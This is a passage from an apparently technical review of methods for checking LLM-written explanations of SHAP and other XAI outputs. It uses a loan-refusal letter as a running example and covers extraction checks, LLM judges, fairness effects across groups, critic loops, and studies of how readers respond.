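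This is encouraging, but the first test is easy. Shuffling usually puts several errors into a text, and the method passes if it detects any one of them. A single reversed sign in an otherwise correct letter is probably more common in practice, and the test doesn't show how often the extraction would miss one. The researchers also didn't report checking the 52 unflagged texts by hand. They assumed these were correct because the first test had gone so well. They do call for more thorough experiments.

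Extraction has an advantage over a single overall score because it identifies which item is wrong. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) uses the same three checks to tell a text generator what to correct.

### Reasons that aren't in the table

Texts often include a reason for a feature's effect, such as "a long loan leaves more time for things to go wrong". The SHAP table contains no reasons, so a program has nothing to compare this with. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues call such statements assumptions, and they tried to score them by perplexity. If a language model gives the N tokens of a sentence the probabilities p₁ to p_N, each based on the tokens before it, the perplexity is

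$$\text{PPL} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{N} p_i\right)^{-1/N}$$

For example, if every token had a probability of 1/10, the perplexity would be 10. The hope is that unreasonable statements are harder to predict and so have higher perplexity. For one small language model, "Exercise is unhealthy" had almost three times the perplexity of "Exercise is healthy".

The researchers first rewrote 47 assumptions from the texts by hand to sound less reasonable, and perplexity rose for 42 of them. In a more realistic test, they reversed the order and the signs of the SHAP values in the prompt, so the generators had to explain, for instance, why scoring goals would reduce a team's chance of an award. Perplexity should have risen, but for the texts by Llama-3 70B and Mistral Large it fell in all four runs. This is probably because a language model can produce a plausible-sounding reason for almost anything, and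 perplexity depends on how plausible the sentence sounds.

For the loan, the wrong letter could even get the better perplexity score. "A critical credit history suggests trouble with repayment" is an easy sentence to predict, but in this credit model a "critical" history lowered the estimated risk. A correct letter would contain a less predictable sentence saying so, and might score worse. The table supports neither sentence, and perplexity doesn't measure that either.

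Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues also compared the generated texts with the ones they had written. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, and the cosine of the angle between two lists measures how similar the texts are. By this measure, the most similar GPT-4o text was the one about the same prediction for 42 of the 60 human texts. With BLEURT, an older measure of similarity, this was true for only 29.

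The similarity measure reflects a text's topic but is nearly useless for checking whether the text is faithful to its source. Reversing the order and signs in the prompt lowered the average similarity by at most 0.011, from between about 0.92 and 0.93. This makes sense because a letter that gets every direction wrong still contains the same words about loans, balances and savings.

### Language models as judges

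Extraction works well for a table with one row per feature but is much harder to apply to a heatmap or to a quality such as clarity. An LLM judge can score a text on any criterion that someone can describe. In G-Eval, a widely used method from 2023, a developer writes the criterion, such as "the letter agrees with the table". The judge expands it into a list of steps, follows them and gives a score from 1 to 5. The final score is the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each. If the judge assigns a probability of 0.6 to 4 and 0.4 to 5, the final score is 4.4.

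Decimals make a language-model judge's score look more precise than it is. Judges tend to favour longer answers, and the order of two answers can affect which one they prefer. They can also favour texts from their own model family. *Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data* (2026) therefore uses judges from two families, Qwen3 and Llama 3.3, to check statements that a language model wrote from large tables. For 16% of the statements, at least one judge did not label the statement as true. But most of the statements that Qwen3 called false differed from the data only by minor rounding.

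Language models used as judges can also make mistakes with units. *Synthetic Data Generation & Multi-Step RL for Reasoning & Tool Use* (2025) reports a manual check of how three older language models graded answers to maths problems when given the correct answers. Gemma-2-27b was too lenient, with a false positive rate of 15%, and GPT-4o was too harsh, with a false negative rate of 10%. Every error involved units. A model checking a loan letter might similarly overlook the difference between 20% and 20 percentage points.

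Judges can check numbers in some cases. In *How well do LLMs reason over tabular data, really?* (2025), a judge with a reference answer recognised 95.8% of correct answers about tables and 98% of incorrect ones. *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* (2026) used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to check whether other language models had cited a table's values correctly. Three annotators reviewed 100 of Claude's judgments and found 92.67% of them right on average.

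A bank always has the SHAP table as the correct answer to check its letters against, so a good judge with the table in its prompt would probably catch most reversed signs. A program still seems better wherever it can do the comparison, because it never misreads a minus sign and the bank can see which item failed.

Language-model judges are less reliable when they stand in for human readers. *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024) repeated a human study, replacing the participants with seven language models. The explanations were for an app that decided whether a driver was over the alcohol limit, or whether a chemical was safe. Participants rated how helpful the explanations were, predicted the app's answers in new cases, and rated their confidence.

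The two best language models reproduced six of the study's nine statistical results. They did well on the prediction questions and worst on confidence. The smaller of two Llama models matched people better than the larger one, so size didn't reliably help. The original study may have been in the models' training data, which would inflate their results.

*Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations?* (2025) found disagreement on individual ratings too. GPT-4o's scores for the completeness and usefulness of one kind of explanation, based on similar cases, differed significantly from people's.

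### XAI-Arena

*XAI-ARENA* (Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer judge, GPT-5.4, on a far larger scale. The judge scored the output of explanation techniques, such as lists of SHAP values, rather than prose written from them. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about text explanations, but they show how a modern judge rates the quality of explanations.

The researchers trained four types of model on synthetic data and on three real datasets about breast tumours, house prices and customers leaving a telephone company. They explained the models with SHAP, LIME and three other techniques: DiCE, which generates counterfactuals; permutation importance, which measures how much worse a model performs after one feature's values are shuffled; and partial dependence plots, which show how the average prediction changes with a feature.

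Each prompt included a description of the data, the type of model, the explanation technique, and an instruction for GPT-5.4 to answer as a developer, a data scientist, a manager or an end user. The judge then scored the explanation from 1 to 7 on eight criteria. The study produced 17,252 evaluations, and these are the averages for the 9,988 that used text without a plot.

| Criterion | Average score | Technique with the highest score |
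|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 5.70 | DiCE |
| Perceived simplicity | 5.03 | Permutation importance |
| Interpretability | 4.82 | Permutation importance |
| Faithfulness | 4.23 | SHAP |
| Task adequacy (enough information to judge the prediction) | 4.09 | SHAP |
| Trust calibration (helping users trust the model neither too much nor too little) | 3.77 | Permutation importance |
| Transparency | 3.03 | SHAP |
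| Actionability | 2.89 | DiCE |

The judge gave lower scores when it answered as an end user. Its simplicity scores were 1.84 points lower in that role than in the developer role. People without technical training would be expected to give lower scores, but the difference may only reflect how GPT-5.4 portrays them, because the main comparison with people averaged over all four roles and did not check the end-user scores separately.

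For that comparison, 48 people rated explanations of two models' predictions about the same telephone customer. The main analysis used four explanations without plots, two from SHAP and two from DiCE. Each was scored on eight criteria, which gave 32 pairs of average scores, with one score in each pair from the judge and one from people. The rank correlation between the judge's scores and people's scores was 0.69, and they differed by 0.87 points on average.

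A correlation of 0.69 is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems. If people and the judge both rate every explanation as clearer than it is actionable, their scores will correlate even if the judge can't tell a good explanation from a bad one. Separate correlations for each criterion avoid this problem. They were 1.00 for simplicity and transparency, 0.80 for faithfulness and 0.39 for clarity, but each rests on only four explanations, and a random ordering of four items matches perfectly one time in 24.

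The correlation for actionability was −0.89, so the judge tended to give its highest scores to the explanations that people scored lowest. A possible reason can be found in the study's example prompt, which contains a counterfactual where a customer's total charges rise from 221.35 to 8,284.91. Nobody could act on this, but it looks like useful advice because it specifies what to change and by how much.

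The judge's faithfulness scores are the most relevant here and the most doubtful. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues compared them with a test that removes features in order of stated importance and measures how much the model's output changes. The two were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.13. The scores correlated strongly, at 0.66 to 0.75, with how stable the explanations were under small changes to the input. But this analysis combined results from SHAP and LIME, and SHAP is generally more stable and rated more faithful, so the difference between the two techniques may account for much of the correlation.

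GPT-5.4, the judge, couldn't run the models being explained, so it couldn't check whether an explanation was faithful to them. It did have the name of the technique, and the choice of technique accounted for about 87% of the variation in its faithfulness scores, so it may have been scoring each technique's reputation. It rated counterfactuals 1.65 points below SHAP, although running the explained model once is enough to confirm a counterfactual. Adding a plot raised the scores on all eight criteria, including faithfulness, even though plotting the same explanation can't make it more faithful.

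A different judge might have given different results. When the researchers repeated the text-only evaluations with Claude Opus 4.7, its scores correlated with GPT-5.4's at between 0.39 and 0.80, depending on the criterion. Mistral Small 4 often agreed much less with the other two. Its interpretability scores correlated at 0.18 with GPT-5.4's and −0.02 with Claude's. Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues recommend using such judges to screen large numbers of explanations and having people do the final evaluation. On this evidence, it seems optimistic to rely on the judges even for screening when the criterion is faithfulness.

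### A misleading letter with perfect scores

A letter can do well on every check against the table and still mislead the applicant:

> The refusal was almost entirely due to your 48-month term, because people who need that long usually struggle to repay. The 0 to 200 marks in your account added a little to the risk. Your unknown savings and "critical" credit history lowered it slightly.

All four values, signs and ranks are correct, and no feature is missing. But duration added 20 percentage points and the balance added 15, so "almost entirely" and "a little" are badly wrong. Rank accuracy can't detect this, because duration would still come first if the balance had added only one point. The extraction model could also record how large the text makes each effect sound, and a program could then check "almost entirely" against duration's actual share of the increase, 20/35 or 57%.

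The claim that people with long loans struggle to repay has no counterpart in the table, so the extraction model can at best list it for a person to approve or delete. No check against the table can find mistakes in the SHAP values themselves either, so the bank can find those only by going back to the credit model.

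## How the text goes wrong and how errors are corrected

Checking a language model's text against the table shows how many errors it contains, but not why they occur. Finding the causes requires reading the faulty texts and changing the prompt one part at a time. Van den Bulck and colleagues did both with explanations written for people whom a model had rejected.

They trained a random forest on each of four public datasets, leaving out protected attributes such as sex and race, and attached a decision to each model's predictions. The decisions are hypothetical, except for the loan refusals.

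| Dataset | The model predicts | Decision | Limit | Protected attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | Bad credit risk | Loan refused | 25% | Sex, age, foreign worker status |
| Saudi employees | Leaving the company | No promotion | 40% | Gender, age, health issues |
| Portuguese pupils | Failing the final year | Compulsory remedial classes | 10% | Sex, age, health |
| Law students | Failing the bar exam | Rejected by law school | 50% | Gender, race |

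Five language models wrote a text of up to 250 words about each of 100 adverse decisions per dataset, using the three largest SHAP values, the person's details, averages for accepted people, the predicted risk and the limit. One version of the prompt included the person's real protected attributes, another left them out, and a third swapped one of them, for example by labelling a woman as a man and keeping the rest of her application the same. The prompt stated that the random forest had not used these attributes.

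Another language model, Grok 4.20, extracted the information from the texts for the accuracy scores. The researchers checked its results for 100 texts by hand and found 94 fully correct. The six mistakes affected three values, one direction, one choice of top features and one predicted risk.

These are the accuracy scores for texts whose prompts included the real protected attributes.

| Language model | Values | Signs | Ranks | Signs, credit texts only |
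|---|---|---|---|---|
| claude-sonnet-4-6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% | 98.0% |
| gpt-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% | 92.7% |
| mistral-large-2512 | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% | 81.0% |
| ministral-14b | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% | 67.8% |
| gpt-4o-mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% | 60.5% |

Each text covers three features, so gpt-4o-mini got nearly one direction wrong per text on average. Claude-sonnet-4-6 got about one direction wrong in every 24 texts.

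The study didn't test Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Sol, so it can't show how often these newer models reverse a SHAP value. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) tested all three on a different task, explaining decisions made by written rules.

### Two causes of plausible falsehoods

In 86% of the sign errors, the text presented a feature that had helped the person as a reason for the adverse decision. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such an error a plausible falsehood, because it sounds reasonable but contradicts the SHAP values. The two small models, gpt-4o-mini and ministral-14b, made this error with more than half of all helpful features, and claude-sonnet-4-6 made it with 3%.

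Some of these errors happen because a language model relies on general assumptions instead of the table. In the Saudi data, having one to five years of work experience always counted in the employee's favour. In 37 of 39 cases, gpt-4o-mini stated the opposite, on the grounds that greater experience "correlates with stability and commitment". The random forest had learned a different pattern, though the claim may be true of employees in general.

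In the credit data, the random forest counted three misleading values of this kind in an applicant's favour: missing or unknown savings, a "critical" history and having no checking account. They account for 43% of the sign errors in the credit texts. gpt-4o-mini never described them correctly, while claude-sonnet-4-6 and gpt-4.1 did so 80% to 94% of the time.

The applicant in the running example has two of the three, so a bank that used claude-sonnet-4-6 couldn't assume each direction in this letter had a 98% chance of being right. With gpt-4o-mini, the applicant would almost certainly read that the "critical" history had counted against them.

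Other plausible falsehoods occur when the language model makes up a reason for the decision because the prompt contains none. In a third of the decisions about pupils, all three of the largest SHAP values pointed towards passing. This is possible because the limit for remedial classes is only 10%, so a pupil's features can bring the estimate down from a higher starting point and still leave it above the limit. The prompt left out the starting point and the SHAP values of the other features, where the real reason would be.

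Both Mistral models often presented strengths as weaknesses. For pupils who had never failed a class, they wrote that "your record shows you've faced challenges in the past". In the Saudi data, gpt-4o-mini even changed the facts. It wrote that employees with outside job offers "have had limited external offers", which was the most common value among accepted employees, and gave this as a reason for the refusal.

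The same could happen to a loan applicant. Suppose the bank refused loans at 25%, as in the study, instead of 50%. An applicant with a short loan and a "critical" history might come down from the starting point of 30% to 26%. The bank would refuse the loan even though every feature helped the applicant. A language model that has to explain the refusal without being given the starting point will probably attribute it to one of the features, most likely the "critical" history.

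The sentence "your critical credit history counted against you" can therefore have either cause, and each needs a different fix. If the word "critical" is the problem, the bank can explain in the prompt that this category lowered the estimate. If the prompt contains no reason for the refusal, the bank needs to add the starting point to the prompt, so that the letter can explain that everything in the application helped, but not enough.

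### How the errors fall on different groups

gpt-4o-mini made its mistake about work experience regardless of who the employee was. But 53% of the women had one to five years of experience, against 26% of the men, so the mistake affected women far more.

A gap like this could come from the label "woman" in the prompt or from the rest of the person's details. Van den Bulck and colleagues use five comparisons to tell these causes apart.

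| Comparison | Texts compared | What a difference points to | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | Two groups, real attributes in the prompt | Either cause, or both | gpt-4o-mini: top feature's direction right for 37% of women and 70% of men |
| Indirect | Two groups, attributes left out | Their other details | mistral-large-2512: 83% of directions right for pupils in poor health, 92% for pupils in good health |
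| Disclosure | Same people, attributes included or left out | Including the attributes | claude-sonnet-4-6: 14.7% of the less important features mentioned to non-white law applicants with attributes included, 28.0% without |
| Direct | Same people, one attribute swapped | The attribute's value | claude-sonnet-4-6: disclaimers about race in 38% of non-white applicants' texts, but 10% when the prompt called them white |
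| Value | Different people, same attributes in the prompt | Their other details, even with the attribute visible | gpt-4o-mini: top feature's direction right for 31% of young employees labelled as older, 68% of employees who really were older |

For work experience, the comparisons clearly point to the employees' details. When the prompt labelled young employees as older, gpt-4o-mini's accuracy on the top feature only fell from 34% to 32%.

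None of the study's 19 statistically significant differences in accuracy involved claude-sonnet-4-6 or gpt-4.1, which make too few mistakes for a clear pattern to form. For the other models, leaving protected attributes out of the prompt didn't solve the problem and sometimes made it worse. gpt-4o-mini changed the facts about outside job offers in 6 of 38 cases when the prompt included the attributes and in 20 when it didn't. Its value accuracy for women fell from 95.6% to 84.2%.

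### What happens when the prompt includes race, health or sex

The better models are not as even-handed in what they include. Of the 34 significant differences in coverage, 17 involved claude-sonnet-4-6. Its texts for law applicants often included a disclaimer that the applicant's gender and race had played no role in the decision. The disclaimer appeared in 12% of texts for white applicants, 38% for non-white applicants and 60% for Hispanic applicants.

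The disclaimer is true, but it takes up space in a text limited to 250 words. Texts with a disclaimer mentioned 10.7% of the less important features, and texts without one mentioned 23.6%. Including race and gender in the prompt cut the share mentioned from 28.0% to 14.7% for non-white applicants. The law data have only three such features, so the drop is from about 0.8 to 0.4 features per text. The disclaimers probably explain only part of this drop, because the published figures imply that even non-white applicants' texts without a disclaimer mentioned at most 24% of these features.

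gpt-4o-mini did something worse with pupils' health. When the prompt labelled healthy pupils as being in bad health, the share of texts that mentioned health rose from 2% to 44%. Among pupils who really were in poor health, nearly half of the mentions claimed that it affected the outcome. The random forest had no information about health, and the prompt made this clear.

To measure tone, the researchers counted words from a standard list of positive and negative words:

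$$S = \frac{n_{\text{positive}} - n_{\text{negative}}}{n_{\text{positive}} + n_{\text{negative}}}$$

gpt-4.1's texts averaged 0.44 for girls and 0.37 for boys, and labelling the girls as boys lowered their score to 0.36. The label therefore caused the difference. But in a text with 20 words from the list, a change of 0.08 means less than one word switching from positive to negative, and the list was developed for product reviews. One pupil would probably never notice, though a school that sent thousands of these texts would be treating boys slightly differently.

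Some differences between groups are fair. Women in the law data more often had above-average grades, and the texts mentioned grades more often when the grades were good. Van den Bulck and colleagues accept this as possible personalisation, but they are much more critical of differences that appear when only the label changes.

### Errors that pass the sign and rank checks

Van den Bulck and colleagues print in full one loan text written by claude-sonnet-4-6. The text scored 100% for values, signs and ranks, but it still contains claims that its source doesn't support.

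One example is the claim that a low balance "signals limited financial cushion", which raised concerns about the applicant's ability to repay. Ng, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Causal SHAP* that SHAP does not distinguish causation from correlation. The SHAP value shows that the balance raised the model's estimate, but it doesn't show that a low balance leads to missed payments, since irregular work could cause both. Sarpong and Commey add that Shapley values have a causal interpretation only under restrictive conditions.

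Ng and colleagues' method estimates which features cause the outcome and gives less weight to those merely correlated with it. This could help a doctor decide what to treat. It's less suitable for a loan refusal letter, because the applicant needs to know which features the bank's model relied on, even if those features don't cause default.

The printed text also gives the applicant "a 70% likelihood of credit risk". This is false precision unless about 70% of applicants with this score are bad risks, which can't be determined from the random forest's 76% accuracy. The text doesn't mention that the model is wrong about roughly one applicant in four. claude-sonnet-4-6 couldn't have reported this because the prompt didn't include the accuracy.

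Editing can also remove uncertainty. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, a language model suggests ways to make texts flow better. In one text about a pupil, perfect attendance "may signal other unmeasured factors". The suggested replacement was "The model associates zero absences with other unmeasured risk factors", which turns a guess into a statement about the model. In another text, a father's job was the most influential factor but had only "slightly boosted" the prediction. The editing model suggested deleting "slightly" as a contradiction, although the most influential factor can still have a small effect.

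### True reasons and useless advice

The printed loan text ends by recommending a much shorter loan, "ideally closer to 18 months", and perhaps a smaller amount. But 18 months is just the average among approved applicants, and nobody ran the model to see whether it would approve this applicant at that length. The amount wasn't among the three features with SHAP values in the prompt. claude-sonnet-4-6 gave advice because the prompt told it to explain what the applicant should do next, but the prompt didn't include a counterfactual to base that advice on.

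To measure how often such advice fails, Arunkumar V used decisions made by written rules, where a program can work out exactly which changes would reverse a refusal. In one case, a family applied for public housing in the United States. It had too many assets and owned a suitable home, and either fact was enough for a refusal. Gemma-4-12B's explanation included only the excess assets. This was accurate, but if the family reduced its assets and reapplied, it would be refused again.

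An explanation passes Arunkumar V's test if changing the facts it cites could reverse the decision without changing the person's request. When several independent reasons each justify a refusal, the explanation has to cite at least one changeable fact from each reason. The study covered 20 language models and 420 decisions from seven rule systems.

The pass rate on refusals with more than one possible reason ranged from 23% for the weakest language model to 99% for the strongest. The five commercial models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, passed between 92% and 99% of the time. Their average fell to 84% on refusals with four or more independent reasons.

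Checking whether the reasons are true doesn't reveal the problem. Among explanations that gave at least one true reason in full, 37% failed the test. LLM judges also missed the problem when asked whether the reasons were correct. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, GPT-6 Luna scored 0.62 at separating good explanations from bad ones. It scored 0.97 when asked whether acting on the explanation would work. Qwen3.8-27B scored only 0.67 on that question, so a bank would have to test its judge before using it.

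Prompting models to tell the person exactly what to change didn't help either. Three smaller models suggested a usable change in over 80% of texts, but the change worked in only 17% to 21%. Asking for every rule behind the refusal worked much better. In all 14 open models that had started with a pass rate below 90%, it raised the rate by 14 to 61 percentage points.

A loan letter can fail in the same way. Suppose the bank also refuses anyone who has been in their job for less than six months, whatever the model's estimate. The SHAP table doesn't contain this rule, so a letter written from it would correctly mention the 48-month term but omit the rule. The applicant would then ask for 24 months, and the bank would refuse again.

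### Stronger models and shorter prompts

The simplest remedy is a better language model. In the fairness study, switching from gpt-4o-mini to claude-sonnet-4-6 cut sign errors from 28.8% to 1.4%. Its output cost 25 times as much per word, but a 250-word text still cost only about a quarter of a cent, not counting the prompt. Van den Bulck and colleagues worry that poorer institutions won't be able to afford better models, but privacy seems a bigger obstacle. A bank can run a small model on its own computers, whereas using a commercial model usually means sending the applicant's data to another company.

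A better model can still give unsupported advice and make unsupported causal claims, as claude-sonnet-4-6 did in the loan text above. It can also add disclaimers unevenly. Leaving protected attributes out of the prompt removes most of the uneven disclaimers and most of the differences in tone, but it doesn't fix the problem with "critical" credit histories.

The two remedies work best together. With protected attributes left out, neither claude-sonnet-4-6 nor gpt-4.1 showed a significant difference between groups. But with 100 people per dataset, the study could have missed smaller differences, and it tested only one prompt, in English.

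### Fixed sentences for the facts

A bank can prevent reversed signs altogether by using a template for every sentence that states a value, direction or rank. *MorphoSHAP* (2026) takes this approach with images. It divides a picture into parts, adds up the Shapley values of all parts with the same shape, and inserts up to three shapes into fixed sentences. It generates the text without a language model, and the paper claims that this guarantees strict faithfulness to the Shapley values.

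The claim holds for signs, but the sentences can still mislead. The program leaves out every shape that counted against the prediction, so the reader sees only the evidence for it. It also takes the size in each phrase from the largest part with that shape, although the score is the total for all parts with that shape. "Large round structure" could therefore describe a part that contributed very little.

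For the loan, a template could write the factual sentences and a language model could write the rest. The bank would still have to check how the two sets of sentences read together. If the template states that the credit history lowered the estimate and the language model adds "we suggest you work on your credit history", the applicant will reasonably conclude that the history was a problem.

### Checking the text before anyone reads it

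The bank can also keep the language model and stop faulty letters before they go out. With the extraction method, for example, it can send only the letters that agree with the table. This should stop most plausible falsehoods, but not unsupported reasons or advice.

A second language model can check for those too. *A Two-Stage LLM Framework for Accessible and Verified XAI Explanations* (Mermigkis, Metaxakis and colleagues, 2026) uses one language model to write the text and another to check it for contradictions, omissions, faulty logic and unsupported causal claims. If the second model rejects a text, it sends its reasons back to the first model for another attempt.

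The researchers tested three fairly small open models on five explanation techniques and labelled the resulting texts by hand. Between 22% and 41% of the first drafts contained an error. Qwen3-30B performed worst at writing the texts but best at verifying them. It judged 95.21% of GPT-OSS-20B's texts correctly, whereas accepting every text would have scored 77.8%.

The published figures imply that about 27 of the 209 faulty texts were still accepted. The share of faulty texts would therefore fall from 22% of all drafts to just under 4% of accepted ones. At that rate, a bank that sent 10,000 letters would still send several hundred with errors. The choice of verifier also matters, because DeepSeek-R1-14B tended to accept faulty texts.

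### The critic loop

*An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* uses feedback from the extraction method to correct texts automatically. The system has up to four parts, which the paper calls agents:

- The narrator writes the text and revises it after feedback.
- The faithful evaluator runs the extraction method and reports only which feature has which kind of error.
- The faithful critic adds the correction, such as "change the influence from positive to negative". One version uses fixed rules, and another has a language model summarise the feedback.
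- The coherence agent suggests changes to make the text flow better.

For the letter that ranked savings second and got the direction of their effect wrong, the evaluator would report a rank error and a sign error. The critic would add that savings lowered the estimate and belong in third place. The narrator would then rewrite the letter, and the evaluator would check it again.

The researchers started with 100 texts by an older DeepSeek model, each covering four features, from five datasets that included German credit. They chose this set, the worst of four, to leave room for improvement. Each text was rewritten up to twice. These are the results when Claude Sonnet 4.5 filled every role.

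| Parts used besides the narrator | Faulty texts at the start | After one rewrite | After two rewrites | Final rank accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | 30 | 6 | 3 | 99.0% |
| Evaluator and critic | 30 | 13 | 9 | 96.0% |
| Evaluator and rule-based critic | 30 | 10 | 8 | 96.0% |
| Evaluator, critic and coherence agent | 30 | 20 | 28 | 86.0% |
| Evaluator, rule-based critic and coherence agent | 30 | 22 | 25 | 87.8% |

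In the simplest version, sign accuracy rose from 95.8% to 100% and rank accuracy from 90.5% to 99.0%. Surprisingly, Claude did better without the critic's corrections. The researchers found that the critic's instructions could be too narrow. In one case, a text listed the features in the right order but introduced the least important one with "most critically". The critic's instructions were to move sentences that were already in the right place and change nothing else. Without such instructions, Claude could add clear phrases like "the second most impactful factor".

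Other language models needed more help. DeepSeek-V3.2 still had 14 faulty texts when only the evaluator was used, and 5 with the critic. For most of the 14, the feedback identified the error but did not give the correction.

The coherence agent harmed the texts the most. In one credit text, it recommended putting all the helpful features together, which broke the order of importance. A human editor might well suggest the same grouping, and readers might prefer it. The bank could allow it if the letter stated the ranking explicitly instead of relying on sentence order.

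Many of the errors left at the end came from the evaluator misreading correct texts, often because words like "slightly" and "minor" didn't make the ranking clear. When five language models extracted the data separately and voted, Claude's simplest version had only one faulty text left, about an applicant's savings. But voting raised DeepSeek's count of faulty texts with the critic from 5 to 9, because weaker models outvoted it.

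Most models stopped improving after two rewrites, even when allowed nine. Explanations that covered more features were also harder to get right. With the rule-based critic, going from four features to eight lowered Mistral Medium 3.1's final rank accuracy from 98.0% to 80.8%, though Claude's fell only from 96.0% to 93.9%.

The reported improvement may be somewhat too large, because the evaluator both guides the rewriting and measures the result. If the evaluator misses a reversed sign, the narrator gets no feedback about the error and the final score doesn't count it. The researchers set such cases aside because they expected few of them. The score also treats a missing value as correct, so deleting a wrong number counts as fixing it.

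The loop also leaves made-up reasons in place. One text about a football team that committed 22 fouls suggested that the fouls reflected a lack of discipline. The rewritten version made the ranking clearer but kept this claim and added that the fouls might have "created an unfavorable impression".

### Choosing a combination

Each remedy deals with different errors, as four possible sentences in a loan letter show.

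| Sentence | Stronger language model | Protected attributes left out | Fixed sentences only | Program check or critic loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Your 'critical' credit history raised the estimate." | Usually avoids it | No reliable effect | Prevent it | Usually catches it |
| "Your sex played no role in this decision." | May include it, more often for some groups | Mostly prevents it | Prevent it | Misses it |
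| "A low balance means you would struggle to repay." | May still write it | No effect | Prevent it | Misses it |
| "Ask for 18 months instead." | May still write it | No effect | Prevent it, unless the template includes advice | Misses it |

Fixed sentences look best in this table, but using them loses most of what a language model adds. A bank that wants more readable letters could use a strong model, leave protected attributes out of the prompt, tell the model not to give reasons for a feature's effect, and check the facts with a program. It could then use a second language model to check for reasons the first one gave anyway.

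Advice needs a counterfactual that also takes the bank's other rules into account. If the bank would still refuse a 24-month loan, the letter shouldn't suggest one.

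## What the text does to its readers

A text can agree with its source in every detail and still not help its reader. Whether it helps depends on what the reader has to do. The loan applicant wants to know why the bank refused, while a loan officer who can overrule the credit model has to decide whether to believe an estimated risk of 56%. Studies of readers measure at least four outcomes, and a good result on one doesn't guarantee a good result on the others.

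| Outcome | How researchers measure it | The loan officer |
|---|---|---|
| Liking the text | Ratings of clarity or usefulness | Would rather read the letter than the SHAP table |
| Feeling that one understands | Agreement with "I understand how the model works" | Feels sure why the estimate is 56% |
| Predicting the model | Questions about its output that have correct answers | Knows whether a 24-month term would bring the estimate below 50% |
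| Relying on the model only when it is right | Decisions, counted separately for right and wrong predictions | Follows good estimates and overrules bad ones |

The last outcome needs two numbers. Let p be the share of predictions that are right, a_r the share of right predictions that the reader accepts, and a_w the share of wrong predictions that the reader accepts. The reader's own accuracy is then

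$$A = p\,a_r + (1-p)(1-a_w)$$

If a text raises both a_r and a_w by δ, the reader's accuracy changes by (2p − 1)δ. Suppose the credit model is right about 80% of applicants, and the letters raise officers' acceptance of both its right and wrong estimates by ten percentage points. The officers' accuracy rises by six points, but they catch fewer of the model's mistakes, which is the reason for having an officer. A study that reports only overall accuracy could count this as a success.

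### Feeling that one understands

The best recent evidence on the second outcome comes from an experiment by Truss and colleagues with texts written by GPT-5.6 Sol. Their 128 participants, recruited online in August 2026, rated seven visualisations twice, once with a text and once without. Half saw all seven without texts first, and the other half saw all seven with texts first. The visualisations included a LIME chart for one person's risk of a heart attack, a SHAP diagram for one patient's risk of death, a ranking of the features in a credit model and a heatmap over a circuit board. Each text had six parts, covering the purpose of the model, the type of visualisation, how to read it, what it showed in this case, an example or analogy, and the practical use.

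After each picture, participants rated two statements from 1 to 5.

| Statement | Picture alone | Picture and text | Estimated gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I understand how the model works | 3.61 | 3.96 | 0.35 | 0.27 to 0.43 |
| I trust the model's prediction | 3.76 | 4.01 | 0.26 | 0.18 to 0.33 |

Both ratings rose for all seven pictures. The gain in understanding was largest for the circuit board (0.53) and smallest for a heatmap over the words of a biography (0.19), though differences this size between pictures could be due to chance. An earlier run in October 2025, with 63 other people and texts written by GPT-4o, gave similar gains of 0.43 and 0.30.

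The effect varied more between participants than the averages suggest. The median participant's average rating for each statement rose by 0.14, equal to one extra point on one of the seven pictures. About 56% of participants felt they understood more with the texts, 19% reported no change and 26% felt they understood less. People who seldom used XAI tools gained the most. However, 59% of the sample said they used such tools at least weekly, which seems very high for a general recruitment website. Some may have thought the question was about chatbots.

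None of this shows that anyone understood the models better, because the study had no questions with correct answers. Someone who misread a chart and became surer of the misreading would count as a success. Truss and colleagues acknowledge this. They found that nearly all of the gain in trust went along with the gain in perceived understanding. Their data fit both of the explanations they offer, that the texts helped people read the pictures or that a logical-sounding text created an illusion of understanding.

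The page times make the second explanation hard to dismiss. The text beside the circuit board is about 200 words long, which takes most people most of a minute to read. The median participant spent 14.8 seconds on that page, including time to answer the questions, and 16.0 seconds on the same page without a text. Most participants can't have read the whole text, yet they reported their largest gain in understanding for this picture. They may have picked out the most useful line, such as the one explaining what yellow means. In the 2025 run, participants spent about twice as long on pages with texts (41 seconds against 21), so they probably read them, and they reported gains of about the same size.

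The comparison condition consisted of the picture, its type, a short description of the scenario and the origin of the data, with no other text in place of the explanation. The study therefore can't separate the effect of the texts' content from the effect of having any competent-looking text on the page.

The prompt may also have raised trust directly. It told GPT-5.6 Sol to include "any relevant accuracy improvements" from the studies that the pictures came from. The circuit-board text therefore includes the finding that heatmaps raised inspectors' balanced accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. That finding is a good reason to use heatmaps, but it doesn't show whether the model is right about this board. Truss and colleagues found such performance claims in three of the seven texts, two favourable and one unfavourable. Without the two favourable texts, the gains fell to 0.31 for understanding and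 0.21 for trust, so these claims explain at most part of the effect.

The result for trust is weaker than the result for understanding for another reason. Participants who see the same picture with and without a text can easily guess which version the researchers hope will do better. The first seven ratings avoid this problem because each participant had seen only one version by then. On these ratings, the gain in understanding was unchanged at 0.35, but the gain in trust was only 0.10, well within the range of chance. Truss and colleagues attribute this to the lower precision of the smaller comparison, but that can't fully explain it, since a gain of 0.26 would still have been statistically significant. Among the 75 participants who passed all the attention checks, the gain was 0.28, just short of significance. It's therefore still unclear how much the texts raise trust among people who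 haven't seen the version without a text.

### Language models as stand-in readers

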